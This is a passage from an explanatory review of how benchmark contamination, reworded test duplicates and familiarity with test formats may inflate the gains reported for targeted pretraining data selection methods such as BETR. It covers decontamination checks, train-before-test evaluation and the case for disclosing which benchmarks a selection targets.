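The other check tested the effect of removing copied test text. Before selecting from DCLM-RefinedWeb, the team searched it for runs of 8 to 13 words that also occur in the Core test sets, ignoring runs that occur more than 10,000 times in the pool, since those are common phrases. They deleted each remaining match, along with up to 200 characters on either side, and split the document at the gap. They discarded documents that needed more than ten splits. Average accuracy was 62.3% with this cleaning and 62.5% without it, a difference well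 within noise.

The team did not remove copies of benchmark examples from Nemotron-CC, because n-gram matching can't detect them in the pool's rephrased text. But about 70% of Nemotron-CC is original web text, where matching would have worked, so copies may have contributed to the results on that pool. They probably didn't contribute much, because BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered text is 4.7 on both pools, and it would likely be higher on Nemotron-CC if copies there had helped BETR a lot.

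Kim and colleagues checked their word-frequency filter more thoroughly, searching samples of up to a million documents from four web collections for 13-word sequences from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions had a match in any sample. The exceptions were BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, whose match rates peaked at 11.3%, 4.9% and 1.4% in FineWeb-Edu. Dropping the matching questions from the evaluation changed the filter's gain over random selection by at most 0.05 points.

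They also removed the matching documents from the DCLM pool, ran the filter again and trained a new model with 1.34 billion parameters. The filter's gain on the targeted benchmarks fell from 4.13 points to 3.40. Copies could account for the 0.73-point drop, but so could chance, because the drop is only about twice the typical variation between two runs. Either way, most of the gain doesn't depend on text that the search can find.

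These match rates come from a sample of one million documents out of 630 million, so they understate how many questions have a copy somewhere in the pool. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched complete training sets instead in *GAPERON*, their paper on a family of open French and English models. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the data for OLMo 2, an open model trained partly on DCLM text, and 1% in the data for its predecessor. Some matches are false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", but others are real. One educational website had published a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations.

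It is harder to tell how much these copies help. OLMo 2 7B was 6.2 points more accurate on the matching questions than on the others, but EuroLLM 9B, a model with different training data, had a gap of 6.4 points. The matching questions may be easier, or they may appear in most web collections.

### Copied sources

A benchmark can also overlap with training data because its makers took their material from the web. Many HellaSwag questions come from the how-to site WikiHow, and only the wrong answers are new. Godey and colleagues found that 19% of the WikiHow questions appear in OLMo 2's training data with the right continuation. OLMo 2 1B scored 4.3 points higher on these than on WikiHow questions overall. Seven other models also did better on them, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Even if memorization explains all of the difference between OLMo 2's advantage and theirs, a few points on a fifth of the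 questions would raise its overall WikiHow score by less than one point.

This overlap matters more for targeted selection than for ordinary filtering, because a filter that targets HellaSwag's training questions will favour WikiHow articles, including those that the test questions were taken from. N-gram cleaning removes the passages that appear in the test but leaves the rest of each article. An evaluator could check for this by comparing gains on the WikiHow questions with gains on HellaSwag's other questions, which come from video captions. None of the work on targeted selection discussed here reports that comparison.

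### How quality filters concentrate copies

Filtering can make copies of benchmark questions more common in the training data than they were in the pool. To measure this, Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school maths problems) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science). Each was a separate document containing the question, any answer options and the solution. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

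The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would retain every question while discarding 95% of the ordinary documents, making the questions 20 times as common in the training data. Keeping 10%, as DCLM-Baseline usually does, would make them ten times as common. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions highly. The team's own classifier, trained on general ratings of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

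Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' training examples. DCLM's positive examples are mostly questions with answers, so a solved exam question closely resembles them. The experiment used only 35 questions, each in a separate, clean document, whereas a real copy may sit in the middle of a long page. It also didn't test a benchmark-targeted filter such as BETR, which would probably rank solved exam questions highly too, since it learns from pages close to benchmark questions.

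If BETR and DCLM-Baseline both filter in a way that raises the share of benchmark copies in the training data, part of the copies' effect cancels in a comparison between the two. It doesn't cancel in a comparison with unfiltered text, so copies are more likely to inflate that multiplier (4.7) than the multipliers over DCLM-Baseline (1.8 and 2.5).

### Reworded questions

N-gram matching misses reworded copies. The ARC-Easy question is "What do the green algae supply to the fungi in this symbiotic relationship?" A worksheet might have the reworded version "In a lichen, which of these does the fungus get from its partner?" The two questions have the same answer but share no run of three words, so a search for runs of 8 to 13 words won't match them.

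Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for duplicates by meaning instead. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark question, they retrieved the closest texts and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the retrieved problem would be enough to solve the test question. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard cleaning method removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

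The definition is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is an ordinary function that does this. Programmers often write such functions, so the 100% figure partly reflects how common the exercises are. What counts as contamination is even less clear for factual questions. A botany page explaining that algae feed the fungus in a lichen covers exactly what the ARC-Easy question tests, but few people would call it contamination, and targeted selection is supposed to find such pages.

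To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the Olmo data they searched. They had a model write new versions of half the puzzles, then fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on those versions. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.9%. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark used as a control, stayed at 28% to 30%. The team calls this shallow generalization, meaning the model got better at the benchmark but not at similar tasks.

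However, guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so the control may have been too hard to show any improvement. The pattern also varied between benchmarks. Reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on unseen MBPP exercises by 7 points and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, by 12 points. Reworded logic puzzles from the benchmark ZebraLogic gave almost no gain on unseen puzzles, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

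In a more realistic test, the team mixed 500 duplicates of MuSR puzzles, four for each of 125 puzzles, into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles without duplicates than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. The rate of four duplicates per puzzle in 10,000 examples matches the team's estimate for MBPP, but the test is less realistic for the benchmark as a whole because half of the puzzles had duplicates at once.

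Nobody seems to have counted reworded test questions in pretraining data selected for a benchmark. The checks by Mizrahi and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues both rely on n-grams. Some indirect evidence suggests that reworded questions are rare in BETR's selection. Its top-ranked documents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest question, and in the Olmo data, duplicates were common only at much higher values. But the two studies used different embedding models, so their cosines aren't strictly comparable, and BETR's figure comes from less than 0.1% of the pool.

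Counting reworded test questions directly would be fairly easy. A researcher could embed random samples of the selected text and the pool, retrieve the nearest documents for each test question, and have a language model judge whether they reword it. If the selection contained more reworded questions per million documents than the pool, the researcher could then remove them and retrain, as Kim and colleagues did with copies.

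### Familiarity with the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study what happens when developers prepare models for a type of test without training them on the test questions, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. Their examples include adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mixture by benchmark results. By this definition, both BETR and DCLM-Baseline count as training on the test task.

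The team compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices, and fitted this formula to the benchmark scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c marks the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

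The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, which was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved greatly, many of them from chance level, while the newer ones had gained little. The newer models' lead therefore seems to come mainly from more training for these kinds of test.

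A further experiment distinguishes practice with a question format from memorisation of the questions. Newer models did no better than older ones on ARC and HellaSwag when scored by likelihood, but they did better when the team turned the same questions into multiple-choice problems answered by letter. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the advantage probably comes from practice with lettered options.

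The same practice may explain part of BETR's accuracy gain on MMLU, but not its compute multiplier on that benchmark, which is based on likelihood scoring.

Other kinds of familiarity, such as recognising a benchmark's typical phrasing, could help in any format. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) call this distributional contamination. The questions are new, but their pattern is so common in the training data that a model can answer without the intended reasoning. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on a leak. They advise evaluators to decide in advance on changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names or numbers, and to report scores on both the original and the altered questions. If a targeted model's lead shrank on the altered questions, some of that lead came from familiarity with the pattern.

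In a simpler test of the word-frequency filter, Kim and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five worked examples before each question, to show every model the expected format. The filter still had the highest average in every setting, ahead of random selection and the other methods. But five examples give a model much less practice than fine-tuning does, so this result rules out only the most superficial kind of familiarity as the explanation.

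### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned equal practice into a general evaluation method. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and scored each one on the test questions from the same benchmark.

The benchmarks' rankings of the models were much more similar after this practice. The average Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks would on average put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues interpret this factor as a model's potential and think that many of the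 differences between benchmark rankings under ordinary evaluation reflect differences in the models' preparation.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a large model will beat a tiny one on almost any benchmark. Models trained on different selections with the same compute differ by only a few points, so their rankings could still vary between benchmarks after practice.

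Train-before-test would be a useful check on targeted data. Suppose a model trained on targeted text scores 62% on a benchmark and one trained on a general selection scores 58%. If both score 68% after the same fine-tuning on practice questions, the original gap came from familiarity. If they score 68% and 64%, the first model learned something from the targeted text that the practice questions couldn't supply. The check takes little compute, since three passes through the MMLU practice material take about 90 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 138 billion in a common pretraining run.

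The fine-tuning experiment by Brandfonbrener and colleagues comes close to this check. Their small CoLoR-Filter model led the one trained on random text by 2.8 points before fine-tuning on the target questions and by 2.5 points after, so little of the gain at that scale comes from familiarity that fine-tuning can supply. Nobody seems to have run the test on BETR.

A lead that survives practice may still be narrow, because the targeted text could have given the model school science facts that help only with ARC. Wider ability has to be tested on benchmarks outside the target set, but gains there can also come from familiarity, because many benchmarks have similar formats. When Godey and colleagues deliberately trained versions of their models on the test sets of several benchmarks, scores also became competitive on benchmarks whose test sets they had left out.

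The most informative version would therefore fine-tune the models separately for each held-out benchmark. For BETR, this could show whether the reversal between Core and Noncore reflects differences in familiarity with the tasks or in knowledge. If the Core-targeted model caught up on Noncore after fine-tuning, it had lacked familiarity with those tasks. If it stayed behind, the selection had left out text that a short round of fine-tuning couldn't replace.

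### The estimate of a twelvefold gain from data

The same problem affects estimates of how much pretraining data has improved. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared progress in data with progress in model recipes, which include architectures, optimizers and other training choices. They took a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on the ten OLMES benchmarks, most of which are multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

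The factor for data is more likely than the factor for models to include familiarity with the benchmarks, because a dataset can give a model practice with exam questions, while a new optimizer contains no text. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, Ultra-FineWeb, comes from the group behind MiniCPM4, which chose positive examples for its classifier based on how they affected benchmark scores. Six of the ten OLMES benchmarks are also in BETR's Core suite, so the OLMES benchmarks are typical of the tests researchers use to compare datasets.

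If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and half of the accuracy gain from data came from familiarity, the other half would correspond to a factor of √12.0 ≈ 3.5, slightly less than the factor for models. The one-half is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real share. Fine-tuning Patel and Han's models on the same practice questions before scoring them would provide an estimate.

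The result also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. BETR saves far more compute on ARC-Easy than on Winogrande, so a suite with more science questions would make data look more important. The factor of 12.0 therefore measures progress on these ten benchmarks, and other abilities may have improved much less.

Model size is another limitation. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of only about 290 million parameters. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from messier text. They add that many model improvements made larger training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in a comparison of small models.

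### When matching the test is legitimate

Some researchers would reply that none of this is a problem, because if a developer wants a model to answer school science questions, training it on text that helps is good engineering. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own work, that developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training data if they can cover every common task in training. They answer that developers should then disclose that the test resembles the training data, and that a model trained on every common task may still fail on an unusual one.

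Zhang and colleagues also accept that ordinary evaluation is useful for judging how well a model performs as it is. A school that wants to use a model tomorrow benefits from the model's familiarity with the task, and doesn't care whether another model could match it after fine-tuning.

The reply works best when the target is the task people will use the model for. Few people need a model to answer ARC-Easy questions. The benchmark is useful as a measure of broader science knowledge, and targeting can raise the score without raising that knowledge by the same amount. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination when it lets a model reach the score without using the ability the developer claims to have measured. By that definition, the same ARC-Easy score could support the claim that a model is good at school science questions, but not the claim that it is a better general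 model.

Readers can judge such claims only if developers disclose the target. Disclosure is easy for a method like BETR, because the target set is an explicit input. Developers can list the benchmarks, say which splits the questions came from and how they removed copies, and report scores on benchmarks not used in the selection. Disclosure is harder for a general quality filter, because a developer who downloads the finished dataset may not know which benchmarks guided its design.
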